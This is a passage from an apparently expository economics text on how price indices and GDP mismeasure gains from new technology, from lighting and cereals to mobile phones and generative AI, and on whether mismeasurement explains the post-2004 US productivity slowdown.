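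Conventional price indices showed almost none of the fall in the price of light. They followed the price of one fuel or lamp until another replaced it and then linked the new one in, so they left out the savings from switching from candles to gas and from gas to electricity. Nordhaus found that they overstated the growth in the price of light by about 3.6% a year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 900 over the whole period.

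### Is light typical?

Light suits this treatment unusually well because it is close to a single service that instruments can measure in lumens, whether the source is whale oil or a fluorescent tube. There is no comparable unit for what a year of schooling or a winter coat provides.

Nordhaus distinguished "tectonic shifts" such as lighting and computing from housing, which changed a lot but stayed recognisable, and from run-of-the-mill products such as basic food. In official data, US real wages rose by a factor of 13 to 18 between 1800 and 1992. He calculated that the factor would be 40 if price indices as a whole overstated inflation by 0.5% a year, and 190 if they overstated it by 1.4% a year.

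Charles Hulten objected that the larger figure implies people in 1800 were impossibly poor. Robert Gordon tests this in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*. If price indices had always overstated inflation by 1.4% a year, the median American household in 1800 would have lived on 39 cents a day in 1992 prices, enough for 1.3 pounds of potatoes and nothing else. Extending the same error back to 1569, the year Pieter Bruegel the Elder died, would leave a household with less than an ounce of potatoes a day, yet the people in Bruegel's paintings look well fed. Price indices must therefore have overstated inflation by less than 1.4% a year for most of that time, or even understated it for some products.

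Gordon found such a product in women's dresses. The CPI for clothing rose by a factor of 7.6 between 1914 and 1993, while the median dress in the Sears catalogue became 33 times as expensive. Higher quality does not explain the gap, since the 1914 dresses had, if anything, better fabric and more decoration. Gordon built a matched-model index and a hedonic index from the same catalogues, and the hedonic index rose much faster. Clothing makers tend to raise prices when they introduce new styles, and the matched-model index missed those increases. The hedonic results cover only dresses, and Gordon extends them to all clothing by guessing that quality changed equally little elsewhere.

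Even for nails, which have changed about as little as any manufactured product, statisticians have to decide what to measure. When wire nails replaced nails cut from sheet metal around 1890, they cost more per pound but less per nail, because a pound contained about 150 wire nails compared with 85 cut ones. However, each wire nail held only about half as firmly. Sichel shows the price both with and without a correction for holding power, since the weaker nail is good enough for many jobs. The NBER's *Tracking the Price of Nails since 1695* (2022) summarises a later version of this work, in which the real price of nails fell by a factor of ten between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century, far less than the price of light fell.

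The error also varied over time. *American Living Standards, 1888-1994* estimates it from what households spent on food and recreation. As families get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, so if that share falls faster than official real incomes can explain, the price index has probably overstated inflation. By this method, the CPI was about right from 1888 to 1919 and overstated inflation by 0.7 percentage points a year from 1919 to 1935, 0.3 in the 1960s, 2.7 from 1973 to 1982 and 0.6 from 1983 to 1994. The method counts any unexplained change in eating habits as error in the price index, so individual figures may be quite inaccurate. Still, the estimates vary too much to justify projecting one period's error back two centuries.

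### The Boskin Commission

The best-known estimate of the total error in the CPI comes from a commission that the US Senate appointed in 1995 under the economist Michael Boskin. It concluded in 1996 that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, gives the parts:

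| Source of error | Points per year |
|---|---|
| New products and quality change | 0.60 |
| Buyers switching between similar items, such as two kinds of apple | 0.25 |
| Buyers switching between categories, such as apples and bananas | 0.15 |
| Buyers switching to cheaper shops | 0.10 |

The first row matters most for measuring technology. If the full amount carried over to the national accounts deflators, it would lower measured US growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year, because consumer spending is roughly two thirds of GDP.

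It is also the least certain row. The commission had no research budget, so it split the CPI into 27 categories and assigned each an error based on existing studies. Robert Gordon, a commission member, describes the procedure in *The Boskin Commission Report*, a retrospective from ten years later. The commission assigned zero error to eight categories, 3.0 percentage points a year to medical and hospital services, and 5.6 to appliances and electronics. Where no study existed, the members used findings on related products, such as computers and televisions for electronic toys.

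The Bureau of Labor Statistics and others objected to this guesswork. They also complained that the commission had neglected products that got worse and had given too little credit for adjustments the Bureau already made. Gordon answers that assuming zero error wherever nobody has looked is also a guess. Other critics, including Nordhaus, thought the estimate too low. Products such as mobile phones often entered the CPI a decade or more after their launch, when their price had already fallen by 80%. The commission had accounted for this delay, but not for what buyers gained from having the products at all.

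Later estimates have changed the commission's total less than its components. Boskin and other members soon reaffirmed the 1.1 points. Gordon's retrospective cut the quality component from 0.6 to 0.4 points because of the evidence on clothing and rents, but it raised the allowance for buyers switching between categories by more, so its total for 1995–96 was 1.2 to 1.3 points. A 2009 study by Mark Bils suggests a larger quality error for durable goods, at 2 points a year, about double the commission's figure.

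The Bureau has since improved its methods. Gordon estimated the remaining error in the mid-2000s at about 0.8 points, or at least 1.0 with a proper allowance for new products and longer lives. In 2018 Moulton, a former official of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimated it at 0.85 points and saw no evidence that the overall problem had got worse since 1996. These estimates draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

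### What US agencies adjust today

When a CPI item disappears and a hedonic model exists, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds the estimated value of any improvement to the old item's price before comparing it with the replacement's price. Suppose a $500 washing machine is replaced by one that costs $540 and has improvements worth an estimated $30. The Bureau compares $540 with $530 and records a 1.9% price increase instead of the 8% that a direct comparison would give.

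The Bureau of Labor Statistics last updated its list of adjusted items in August 2025. It uses hedonic methods for:

- most clothing and footwear, and watches
- refrigerators, washers, dryers, cookers and microwave ovens
- televisions, other video equipment and cameras
- phones and smartwatches
- internet access, cable and satellite television, and landline and wireless phone service

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also adjusts rents in the CPI, mainly for the ageing of buildings. For computers and cars, it estimates the cost of added features instead, so if an optional extra becomes standard, its cost counts as an improvement in quality rather than a price increase. Most other items get no such adjustment, including computer software, video games, medical care, prescription drugs, legal services and college tuition. Ehrlich and colleagues put the share of CPI goods with hedonic adjustment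 at about 7.5%. The Federal Reserve Board uses hedonic estimates of microprocessor prices after 2006 in its industrial production figures.

Hedonic adjustment can raise measured inflation as well as lower it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculated the CPI without any quality adjustments and found that their overall effect was modest. Without them, it would have recorded higher prices for phones, televisions and computers, but lower prices for most clothing and footwear.

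### Adjusting everything that shops sell

Item-by-item adjustment takes a lot of work, which is one reason agencies do so little of it. Shops now record every sale, with the price and quantity of each product, and Ehrlich and colleagues used these records to apply the imputation method at scale. For headphones, memory cards, coffee makers, boys' jeans and work shoes, they had detailed descriptions and ran ordinary regressions. For food, they had only abbreviated labels, so they trained neural networks to predict prices from the text.

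Their hedonic indices rose between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points a year more slowly than a traditional matched-model index, with the largest gaps for consumer technology. Part of each gap comes from accounting for buyers who switch to cheaper products, not from quality adjustment. The indices cover only a small selection of products, so they do not give an estimate for the whole CPI. For food, a traditional index built from the same sales records closely tracks the official one, which suggests that the gap for food comes from the method rather than the price data.

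Using hedonic methods, Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* that the average price of notebook computers had risen because buyers had moved to better models. A retailer's average selling price is therefore a poor guide to inflation.

More data has not settled which method to use. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried an index that infers quality from market shares, reasoning that a product that sells well at a high price must be good. It ran 3.2 to 12.4 points a year below the traditional index, and the result depended heavily on the rule for which products count as established. For at least one group of products, then, two modern methods differ by about six points a year or more on the same sales records.

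## How are the gains from new and free products counted?

Matched-model and hedonic indices compare a new product with older ones of the same kind. Neither can value the first mobile phone, because no earlier product was similar enough to compare it with. If statisticians start tracking a new product only once it has two recorded prices, they leave out whatever buyers gained when it first appeared. Economists call this error new-goods bias.

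### The price at which nobody would buy

In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested treating a new product as if it had been on sale all along, but at a price nobody was willing to pay. The lowest such price is called the reservation price. The launch then counts as a price cut from the reservation price to the actual price, and a price index can include it like any other price cut.

Suppose a service would attract no subscribers at $40 a month, and each $1 price cut would add 50,000. At $20, it has a million subscribers. The keenest subscribers would have paid almost $40, so they gain almost $20 a month, while the least keen gain almost nothing. The average gain is $10, so the service is worth $10 million a month more to subscribers than the $20 million they pay. This extra value is called consumer surplus, and on a graph it is the area under the demand curve and above the price.

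Nobody can observe a reservation price, because nothing sells at that price. Economists estimate how sales respond to price within the range sellers have charged, then extend the demand curve up to the price at which sales would reach zero.

*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) estimates the consumer gain from Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989, when it already sold plain and honey-nut Cheerios. It puts the reservation price at $7.14, about twice the $3.48 that shoppers paid, and the consumer surplus at $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents per American. The launch also gave General Mills a reason to charge more for honey-nut Cheerios, because some customers put off by the higher price would now switch to the new cereal instead of a rival's. Allowing for this reduces the estimated gain to $66.8 million a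 year.

Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal consumption. Hausman reasoned that if they all had reservation prices of about twice their selling prices, the official price index for cereal was about 25% too high, or 20% after allowing for higher prices on existing brands. That estimate seems too large, because it multiplies the new brands' share of sales by the full gap between the two prices, as if shoppers would have bought just as much at double the price. By definition, they would buy nothing at the reservation price. With a straight demand curve, the gain to shoppers is half as large, which makes the error about 12%, and it is smaller still if the curve bends towards the origin, as Hausman's does.

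*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) applies the method to mobile phones, which reached the US market in 1983. In the thirty largest metropolitan areas, a 1% higher price was associated with about 0.5% fewer subscribers. If that percentage response holds at every price, mobile phones were worth $49.8 billion a year to their users beyond what they paid. Assuming a straight-line demand curve instead gives $24.2 billion, about as much as Americans spent on mobile service. Hausman considers the straight line too cautious because it implies that nobody would pay more than $97 a month, even though typical use in New York already cost $125. He puts the annual gain between $31 billion and $50 billion.

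The top of that range depends on where Hausman stopped counting. When a 1% price rise reduces sales by less than 1%, total spending keeps rising with the price, and the area under the demand curve is infinite. He therefore counted only the part below the 1985 price. He calls the result a slight underestimate, but the estimated curve gives no reason to think the missing part is small.

Mobile phones entered the CPI 15 years after their launch. By then they were worth over $100 billion a year to consumers, according to Hausman (2003) in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made no adjustment for that gain.

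### Can anyone estimate the demand curve?

All these figures depend on how steep the demand curve is, which is hard to estimate because prices also respond to demand. If a cereal becomes fashionable and its maker raises the price, sales and price go up together, and shoppers look as if they hardly care about price. To isolate price changes unrelated to demand, Hausman used a brand's price in other cities. He assumed that price movements shared by many cities reflect the cost of making the cereal, while changes in demand are local.

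Timothy Bresnahan disputed this assumption in a comment published with Hausman's chapter. A national advertising campaign raises demand in every city at once, and if shops raise their prices in response, Hausman's method wrongly attributes the increase to costs. This makes the estimated demand curve too steep and the estimated reservation price and surplus too high. Bresnahan did not object to the form of the demand system, which lets some cereals be closer substitutes than others. That form matters, because the estimated surplus roughly tripled when Hausman fitted a simpler model that treats all cereals as equally close substitutes.

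Hausman later offered an argument that doesn't require estimating a demand curve. Launching a cereal cost $20 million to $40 million in advertising and promotion in the first year alone. A company will spend that only if it expects to charge well above the cost of production, which it can't do if shoppers see the new cereal as interchangeable with existing ones. With a straight demand curve, consumer surplus is half the company's profit before launch costs, so a $30 million launch implies an expected surplus of at least $15 million.

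This is a good reason to believe that new brands are worth something to shoppers, but it applies to launches on average, and companies withdrew more than half of the roughly 190 cereals they introduced between 1980 and 1992. Hausman also concedes that much of the profit may be taken from rivals, in which case society gains less than shoppers do, or even loses.

### Feenstra's shortcut

No statistical agency could estimate a demand curve for each of the thousands of products that appear every year. Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, showed how to correct an index using only spending data and a single elasticity:

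corrected index = ordinary index × (continuing share now ÷ continuing share before)^(1/(σ − 1))

The ordinary index covers products on sale in both periods. The "continuing share" is the fraction of all spending in each period that goes to those products. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when products easily replace one another.

If new products draw a lot of spending away from old ones, buyers must see some advantage in them. The size of that advantage depends on σ. A brand almost identical to its rival needs only a tiny advantage to win 5% of the market, but a product unlike anything else has to be much more valuable to win the same share.

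Feenstra's formula assumes that demand for each product has the form *k* × price^(−σ), so sales shrink as the price rises but never reach zero, and the reservation price is infinite. The gain is still finite if σ is above one, because the consumer surplus between the current price and infinity equals spending on the product divided by σ − 1.

Suppose new products take 5% of spending and no products disappear. The continuing share falls from 1 to 0.95. If σ is 4, the correction is 0.95^(1/3) = 0.983, which lowers the index by 1.7%. If σ is 2, the correction lowers it by 5%. If products with 3% of last period's spending had also disappeared, the ratio would be 0.95 ÷ 0.97, and with σ at 4 the correction would lower the index by only 0.7%.

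The assumed shape matters as much here as it did for mobile phones. This table compares Feenstra's formula with the gain under a straight demand curve that has the same slope at the current price, again for new products with 5% of spending:

| σ | Feenstra's formula | Straight demand curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, prove that Feenstra's formula always gives at least twice the gain that a straight-line demand curve does. They also compared the formula with a more flexible model, using sales of 19 kinds of frozen orange juice at one Chicago-area supermarket. They estimated the gain to juice buyers from two new kinds at 0.83% with the formula and 0.13% with the flexible model. A factor of about two came from the shape of the demand curve. The other factor of three arose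 because their estimates from the flexible model showed shoppers much more willing to switch between juices.

Diewert and Feenstra nevertheless regard the simple formula as the practical choice for agencies. The flexible model needs up to 190 parameters for 19 products and would be very hard to estimate on most datasets.

### Imports, hotels and restaurants

Christian Broda and David Weinstein applied Feenstra's method to US imports, counting the same good from a different country as a different variety. They estimated about 30,000 elasticities. The number of imported varieties roughly quadrupled over some thirty years. The import price index corrected for this growth fell about 1.2% a year faster than the ordinary index, leaving it about 30% lower after three decades. The gain to Americans was much smaller, at about 3% of real income, because imports were only around a tenth of the economy.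 That is about a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year over the period.

New products also cause an error when they drive old ones off the market. If an item disappears, statisticians often assume that its price would have changed in the same way as the prices of similar items still on sale. But items tend to disappear because something better has replaced them, so the survivors' prices are a poor guide. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much growth this hides. If replacements improve faster than survivors do, survivors must steadily lose market share, and the paper uses that loss to calculate the missing growth. The arithmetic is much like Feenstra's. With σ at 4, a yearly loss of 1.5% of survivors' share implies half a percentage point of missing growth.

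Aghion and colleagues also found missed growth of half a point a year for US private business outside farming between 1983 and 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants. Manufacturing contributed little, possibly because they tracked establishments, such as factories and restaurants, rather than products. A factory that replaces its old product with a better one counts as a survivor, and so would an AI company that releases a new model from its existing offices.

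### Paying people to go without

Feenstra's formula and Hausman's demand curves both start from what people spend. A free product has no share of spending, so Feenstra's formula values it at zero however much people use it. To value free products, economists need another way to measure what people would give up for them.

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), where the B stands for benefits, adds the change in consumer surplus from new and free goods to conventional growth. It measures that change with choice experiments, a method set out in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018). Each respondent chooses between keeping a product and going without it for a fixed time in return for a sum of money. The sum varies at random across respondents, so the proportion who accept at each level traces out a demand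 curve.

For Facebook, some respondents faced a real choice and received the money only if they stayed off the site. This gave them a reason to answer truthfully, because anyone who exaggerated the amount they needed might miss out on a payment they would have accepted. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and about $38 in 2017.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points to annual welfare growth, and that improvements in smartphones added about 0.63. The smartphone figure is surprisingly large, about the same as the annual error that the Boskin Commission attributed to quality change and new products across the entire CPI. Either the Commission's estimate was far too low or participants in the experiments put a very high value on their phone cameras.

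### What generative AI is worth to its users

The same group has surveyed Americans about chatbots several times. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each user whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one of seven sums between $1 and $500. They fitted a curve to the answers and took the area under it up to $500 as the average monthly value per user. To estimate the total annual value, they multiplied this by twelve and by an outside estimate of the number of users aged 18 to 64.

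| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a third survey put the consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the increase over those months came entirely from new users. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024. The main developers earned about $7 billion in the US from generative AI that year.

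Users therefore appear to receive far more than they pay. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on generative AI in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the benefits of major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

The average is far from the median because a minority of users reported very high values. About 12% refused even $500. The method counts each of their valuations as exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Nearly half of the $172 billion therefore comes from people whose actual valuations are unknown. If the 1,908 respondents were split evenly among the seven sums, about 270 would have seen the $500 offer and about 30 would have refused it.

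Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the cap makes their total conservative, which is true if the refusals were sincere, but it also makes the total somewhat arbitrary. The average and median in the table imply that extending the fitted curve to $1,000 would raise the average to about $200, and that with no cap it would be infinite. Hausman had the same problem with mobile phones. The median does not depend on the cap, and it more than tripled in eight months, but at $11.48 it is a much lower estimate of what AI is worth to a typical user.

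### Objections to the surveys

These surveys were hypothetical, so nobody had to stop using AI. People who answer hypothetical questions may refuse $100 on principle, or because they don't believe the offer, but accept it if someone hands them the cash. Collis argues that a design with real consequences reduces this problem, and it probably does for Facebook. The AI estimates have a weaker defence, which is that any bias is likely to be similar in each survey, so the changes are more reliable than the levels. That defence would fail if recent AI users answer such questions differently from early users.

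A second difficulty is that people generally demand much more to give something up than they would pay to acquire it. Income limits what someone can pay but not what they can ask for. In the 2018 paper, the median respondent wanted more than $17,000 to go without search engines for a year, which few people would or could pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that compensation is the right measure for something people already have. Theory supports them, since Hausman's calculations also measure how much extra income people would need to be equally well off without the product. But standard theory also predicts that the two amounts will be close for anything worth little relative to income. If the amounts differ widely for a chatbot with a median value of $11 a month, people may be reacting to the idea of losing it as well as to its usefulness.

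Someone who gives up AI for a month can postpone some tasks until the month is over, so they might require more than twelve times as much money to give it up for a year. On the other hand, part of AI's value may be an advantage over other people. A job applicant might want $200 to write applications without AI while competitors use it, but lose much less if nobody had it. The surveys measure only the value of AI to someone when others keep using it. They also leave out harms and benefits to people other than the user, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge.

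For a forecaster, the most important objection is that a large surplus does not imply fast growth. The rise from $116 billion to $183 billion is about 0.2% of US GDP, so counting it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth over the year. Even that would not show an acceleration. GDP also missed large gains from free radio, television and web search, so missing those from AI may only continue a steady error. To show that AI had sped up welfare growth, economists would need comparable estimates for the free products of earlier decades, but nobody ran choice experiments on television in the 1950s.

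GDP-B partly addresses this by converting levels into yearly contributions to growth. But tracking each product separately can mislead. If chatbots replace most of what people did with search engines, the compensation people want for giving up search will fall. Nobody is worse off, because search is still available and free, as Hausman explained for older products generally. Yet adding up the changes for each product would show a loss on search and understate AI's contribution.

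The surveys also show much slower growth than estimates based on AI's performance. Consumer surplus rose 58% in a year, while Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew about 24-fold in 2025. Some of the difference arises because businesses buy much of that output, and a survey of individuals is a poor way to value it. But value per user also fell between March and July 2026 while models kept improving, which suggests that many people already have as much capability as they can use in a chatbot.

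### Adding leisure, health and inequality

Consumer surplus is still about products, and people also care how long they live and how much they have to work. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built an index that includes these in their 2016 article *Beyond GDP?* They imagine someone who is about to live a life in a given country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor there, or how long they will live. In simplified form, the value of that life is

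life expectancy × (value of being alive + average of log consumption + value of leisure)

Jones and Klenow calculate the proportion by which everyone's consumption in the United States would have to change to make life there as attractive as life in the country being compared. This measures everything in the index in units of consumption.

Inequality lowers measured welfare because the measure uses the logarithm of consumption, which makes an extra dollar worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Two people who consume 20 and 80 have the same average consumption as two who consume 50 each, but the average of their logarithms is the same as if each consumed 40. The inequality therefore lowers welfare as much as a 20% cut in everyone's consumption would.

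These corrections can be large. French income per person was about 67% of the American level in the data Jones and Klenow used, but France scored about 92% on their index. French people consumed a smaller share of their income, which lowered the score, but they lived longer, worked less and had less inequality. France's life expectancy of about 80 years, compared with about 77 in the US, added around 15 percentage points.

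The index would capture some effects of AI that GDP misses. On those figures, a medicine that raised life expectancy by 1% would be worth about as much as a 4% rise in consumption, while GDP would include little more than the medicine's sales. If AI let people earn the same income in fewer hours, the index would rise and GDP would not change. If the profits from AI went mainly to a few owners who spent them, the index would rise by less than average consumption would.

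The index would miss other effects of AI. Its consumption data come from household surveys and national accounts, so it carries over the errors in their deflators and leaves out the value of a free chatbot. It counts time out of work as leisure, so a worker who lost a job to AI would be recorded as having less to spend and more free time. Life expectancy is based on recent death rates, so a danger from AI would not affect the index until people had died from it.

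An economist could add the surplus from free AI to consumption before calculating the index. They would need to know how that surplus is divided between rich and poor, because the index gives more weight to gains for poorer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much users valued AI. If that is right, free AI is worth more to poorer users as a proportion of what they consume, although only people who use it benefit.

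## Did measurement error hide faster progress in the computer age?

Labour productivity in the US business sector grew 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2004, then only 1.4% a year over the next decade. Smartphones, social networks and online video spread in those slower years, and some economists and technology executives concluded that the statistics were wrong. Free services such as YouTube and Google searches add to GDP only through advertising revenue, as the American Economic Association's *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017) explains. If the gains missing from GDP were large enough, productivity growth did not actually slow.

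The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein believed that official figures had understated US productivity growth over the whole sixty years to 2017, perhaps substantially. He may well be right, but a steady error cannot explain why growth fell after 2004.

### The error must have grown

If true productivity growth stays at 3% a year, measurement error must double from one percentage point to two for recorded growth to fall from 2% to 1%.

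The actual slowdown was about 1.8 points, so measurement error would have had to grow by that much to explain all of it. The Boskin Commission's estimate for new products and quality change implied an error of about 0.4 points in GDP growth in the 1990s. The error would therefore have had to grow from 0.4 to about 2.2 points, a more than fivefold increase.

### Correcting both periods

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected the data from before and after 2004 in the same way. They started with information technology, where the official prices had obvious faults. From 2010 the official price index for personal computers moved almost exactly in line with their average selling price, which would mean computers had stopped improving. One cause was that statisticians tracked domestic and imported computers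 separately, so they missed the saving when a firm switched to a cheaper import.

On the corrected figures, computer prices fell about 27% a year from 1995 to 2004, compared with 19% in the official index. After 2004 they fell about 19% a year, compared with 7%. The error in the official index therefore grew from 8 percentage points a year to 12, as it must have if the illusion theory is right.

However, the measurement error's effect on GDP shrank, because production had moved abroad. GDP covers domestic production, so an imported computer is added as investment and subtracted as an import, and an error in its price largely cancels out. US production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% by 2014. As a rough guide, an 8-point error on 2.9% of output hides 0.23 points of growth, while a 12-point error on 0.5% hides only 0.06.

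Adding each correction to the one before makes the slowdown larger:

| US business labour productivity, growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 |
| Corrected prices for computers and communications equipment | 3.53% | 1.57% | 1.96 |
| Also for software and specialised equipment | 3.64% | 1.63% | 2.01 |
| Also counting more intangible investment | 3.75% | 1.62% | 2.13 |

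The last row treats spending on things like training, design and reorganisation as investment. Some smaller corrections reduce the slowdown instead. When American firms switched to Chinese suppliers around 2000, import price indices missed most of the saving, so statisticians understated imports and overstated US output. Fixing this lowers growth before 2004 by about 0.1 points a year. Allowing for fracking, online shopping and better internet access raises growth slightly more after 2004 than before. Together these changes reduce the slowdown by about 0.2 points, to roughly 1.9, which is close to the official figure.

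The corrections change TFP even less, because the errors in output and in capital partly cancel. Suppose statisticians miss some growth in investment every year for a long time, so that they miss the same growth in the capital stock. Then

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (investment's share of output − capital's share of income) × growth missed

If investment is 20% of output, capital earns 35% of income and statisticians miss 2 percentage points of investment growth, they understate output growth by 0.4 points and capital's contribution to it by 0.7 points. True TFP growth is then 0.3 points lower than measured. In the first years, true TFP growth is higher than measured, because investment counts as output at once while the capital stock takes time to build up.

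Byrne and colleagues also found that productivity slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as retailing and most manufacturing. The growing share of services explains almost none of the slowdown, since the results barely change if every industry keeps its 1987 weight.

Their weakest evidence is on software and specialised equipment, where they had few price studies and relied on judgement. These categories grew from 57% to 68% of investment in information technology. As a check, they assumed software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than recorded, but only after 2004. Even this assumption added only about 0.1 percentage points to labour productivity growth.

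Their answer on free services depends partly on how output is defined. They argue that people watching online videos are using their own time to produce their own enjoyment, as they did with television, and that this is not market output. Counting advertising-funded content as household consumption would change business productivity growth by less than 0.01 percentage points. A reader who cares about welfare could reject that definition, but the welfare estimate the paper cites, based on time spent online, adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year, far less than the slowdown.

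### How much output would have to be missing?

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, tested the theory without correcting any prices. Economy-wide productivity growth was about 0.32 percentage points a quarter lower after 2004 than in the decade before. Over 43 quarters this compounds to 15%, so without the slowdown US output in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. The published version, Syverson (2017), put the gap at $3 trillion or more. If the slowdown was a measurement error, Americans in 2015 were receiving uncounted benefits worth that much, which they had not received in 2004.

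Studies of what households would pay for broadband gave far smaller figures, at most $132 billion a year. The largest estimate came from valuing people's time. Syverson counted nearly eleven hours of leisure a day for everyone, valued them at the average after-tax wage, and assumed that internet access was worth 3% of the combined value of income and leisure. Even with these generous assumptions, the gain since 2004 was $842 billion, less than a third of the gap. But the method assumes that the internet was worth no more to each user in 2015 than in 2004, so the whole gain comes from more people having broadband.

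More recent surveys have produced larger estimates. The GDP-B figures for Facebook and smartphone improvements add up to about 0.7 points of welfare growth a year, nearly half of the 1.5-point slowdown that Syverson reports for private business. That weakens this test, but it doesn't show that the slowdown was an illusion, because mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if uncounted gains were larger after 2004 than before. Mobile phones and the web were already spreading before 2004, and statisticians missed much of their value too.

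Syverson also calculated how much the industries that supposedly produced the hidden output would have had to grow. Computer makers, computer services and the entire information sector, including telecoms and film, made up only 7.7% of GDP in 2004. Their recorded real output grew 64% by 2015. To account for the missing $2.7 trillion, that output would have had to grow almost fivefold, and output per worker would have had to rise 363%. The comparable gain in durable goods manufacturing, the fastest-growing major sector in the earlier boom, was 83% in a decade.

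Another test compares GDP with gross domestic income. If firms were paying workers to make products they gave away, income should exceed recorded output. It did, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and after 2004 the growth in income came from profits while labour's share fell.

Probably the best-known test compares countries. Labour productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from an average of 2.6% a year to 1.4%. Spain was the only exception. If uncounted digital gains were responsible, countries that used or produced more digital technology should show larger slowdowns. Syverson found no relation between the size of a country's slowdown and the share of its households with broadband, or the size of its digital industries once he excluded Ireland, an outlier.

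With only about 25 countries, this test can't detect a small effect. The broadband result is imprecise enough that a country with 70% coverage could have had a slowdown about 0.6 points larger than one with 30% coverage. The test still counts against digital mismeasurement as the main cause of the slowdown. The slowdown has also lasted. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, counted 27 of 32 OECD countries with slower growth after 2004.

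Overall, the evidence is strong that most of the slowdown in market productivity was real. Trend estimates based on official data should therefore not assume that the weak decade after 2004 was actually a boom that the data missed.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson also co-wrote the main argument that official statistics mislead when a major new technology arrives. It concerns investment that firms make but nobody records, a separate problem from prices or free products. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a general-purpose technology, one useful across most of the economy, rarely pays off unless the firms that buy it also redesign processes and retrain staff. Factories took about a generation to change their layouts to suit electric power.

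This work creates lasting assets, but accountants mostly treat it as a running cost. A firm doing this work appears to produce less with the same labour and equipment. Later the new processes raise output, and because nobody recorded them as capital, the increase looks like a rise in productivity.

Suppose a firm produces 100 a year. In period 1 it moves a tenth of its staff and equipment from making goods to redesigning its work, which creates intangible capital worth 10. In period 2 everyone returns to making goods, and the new processes add 3 to output. To isolate the error, assume that the extra 3 is an ordinary return on the investment and that technology never changes:

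| | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| Measured TFP growth | – | −10% | +14% |
| True TFP growth | – | 0% | 0% |

The error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly forming a J on a graph. In the long run, when intangible investment and the intangible capital stock are growing steadily, the error in productivity growth disappears.

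Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the size of this hidden capital. If firms with an extra $1 million of computers are typically worth $3 million more on the stock market, investors must see another $2 million of value in assets that are not on the balance sheet. The published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), estimates that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, after accounting for intangible assets tied to computer hardware and software.

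That gap is large, but it is in the level. It would amount to about 0.5 points of growth a year if it had opened over thirty years, or 1.1 points if it had all opened after 2004. The 2018 paper claims only that part of the slowdown may be due to unrecorded investment. By contrast, in the table of corrections above, counting more intangibles made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger. Byrne and colleagues used estimates of what firms had spent, while the J-curve estimate depends on what investors believed the results were worth. Share prices also rise when investors expect a firm to gain market power or are too optimistic, and the method could count either effect as useful capital, which is a serious concern for anyone who wants to apply it during an AI boom.

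The J-curve also makes it easy to explain away disappointing data. Productivity growth would be weak if firms were investing heavily in a technology that will pay off later, but it would also be weak if the technology were not very useful. The two cases differ only in whether growth later rises.

### Could AI be different?

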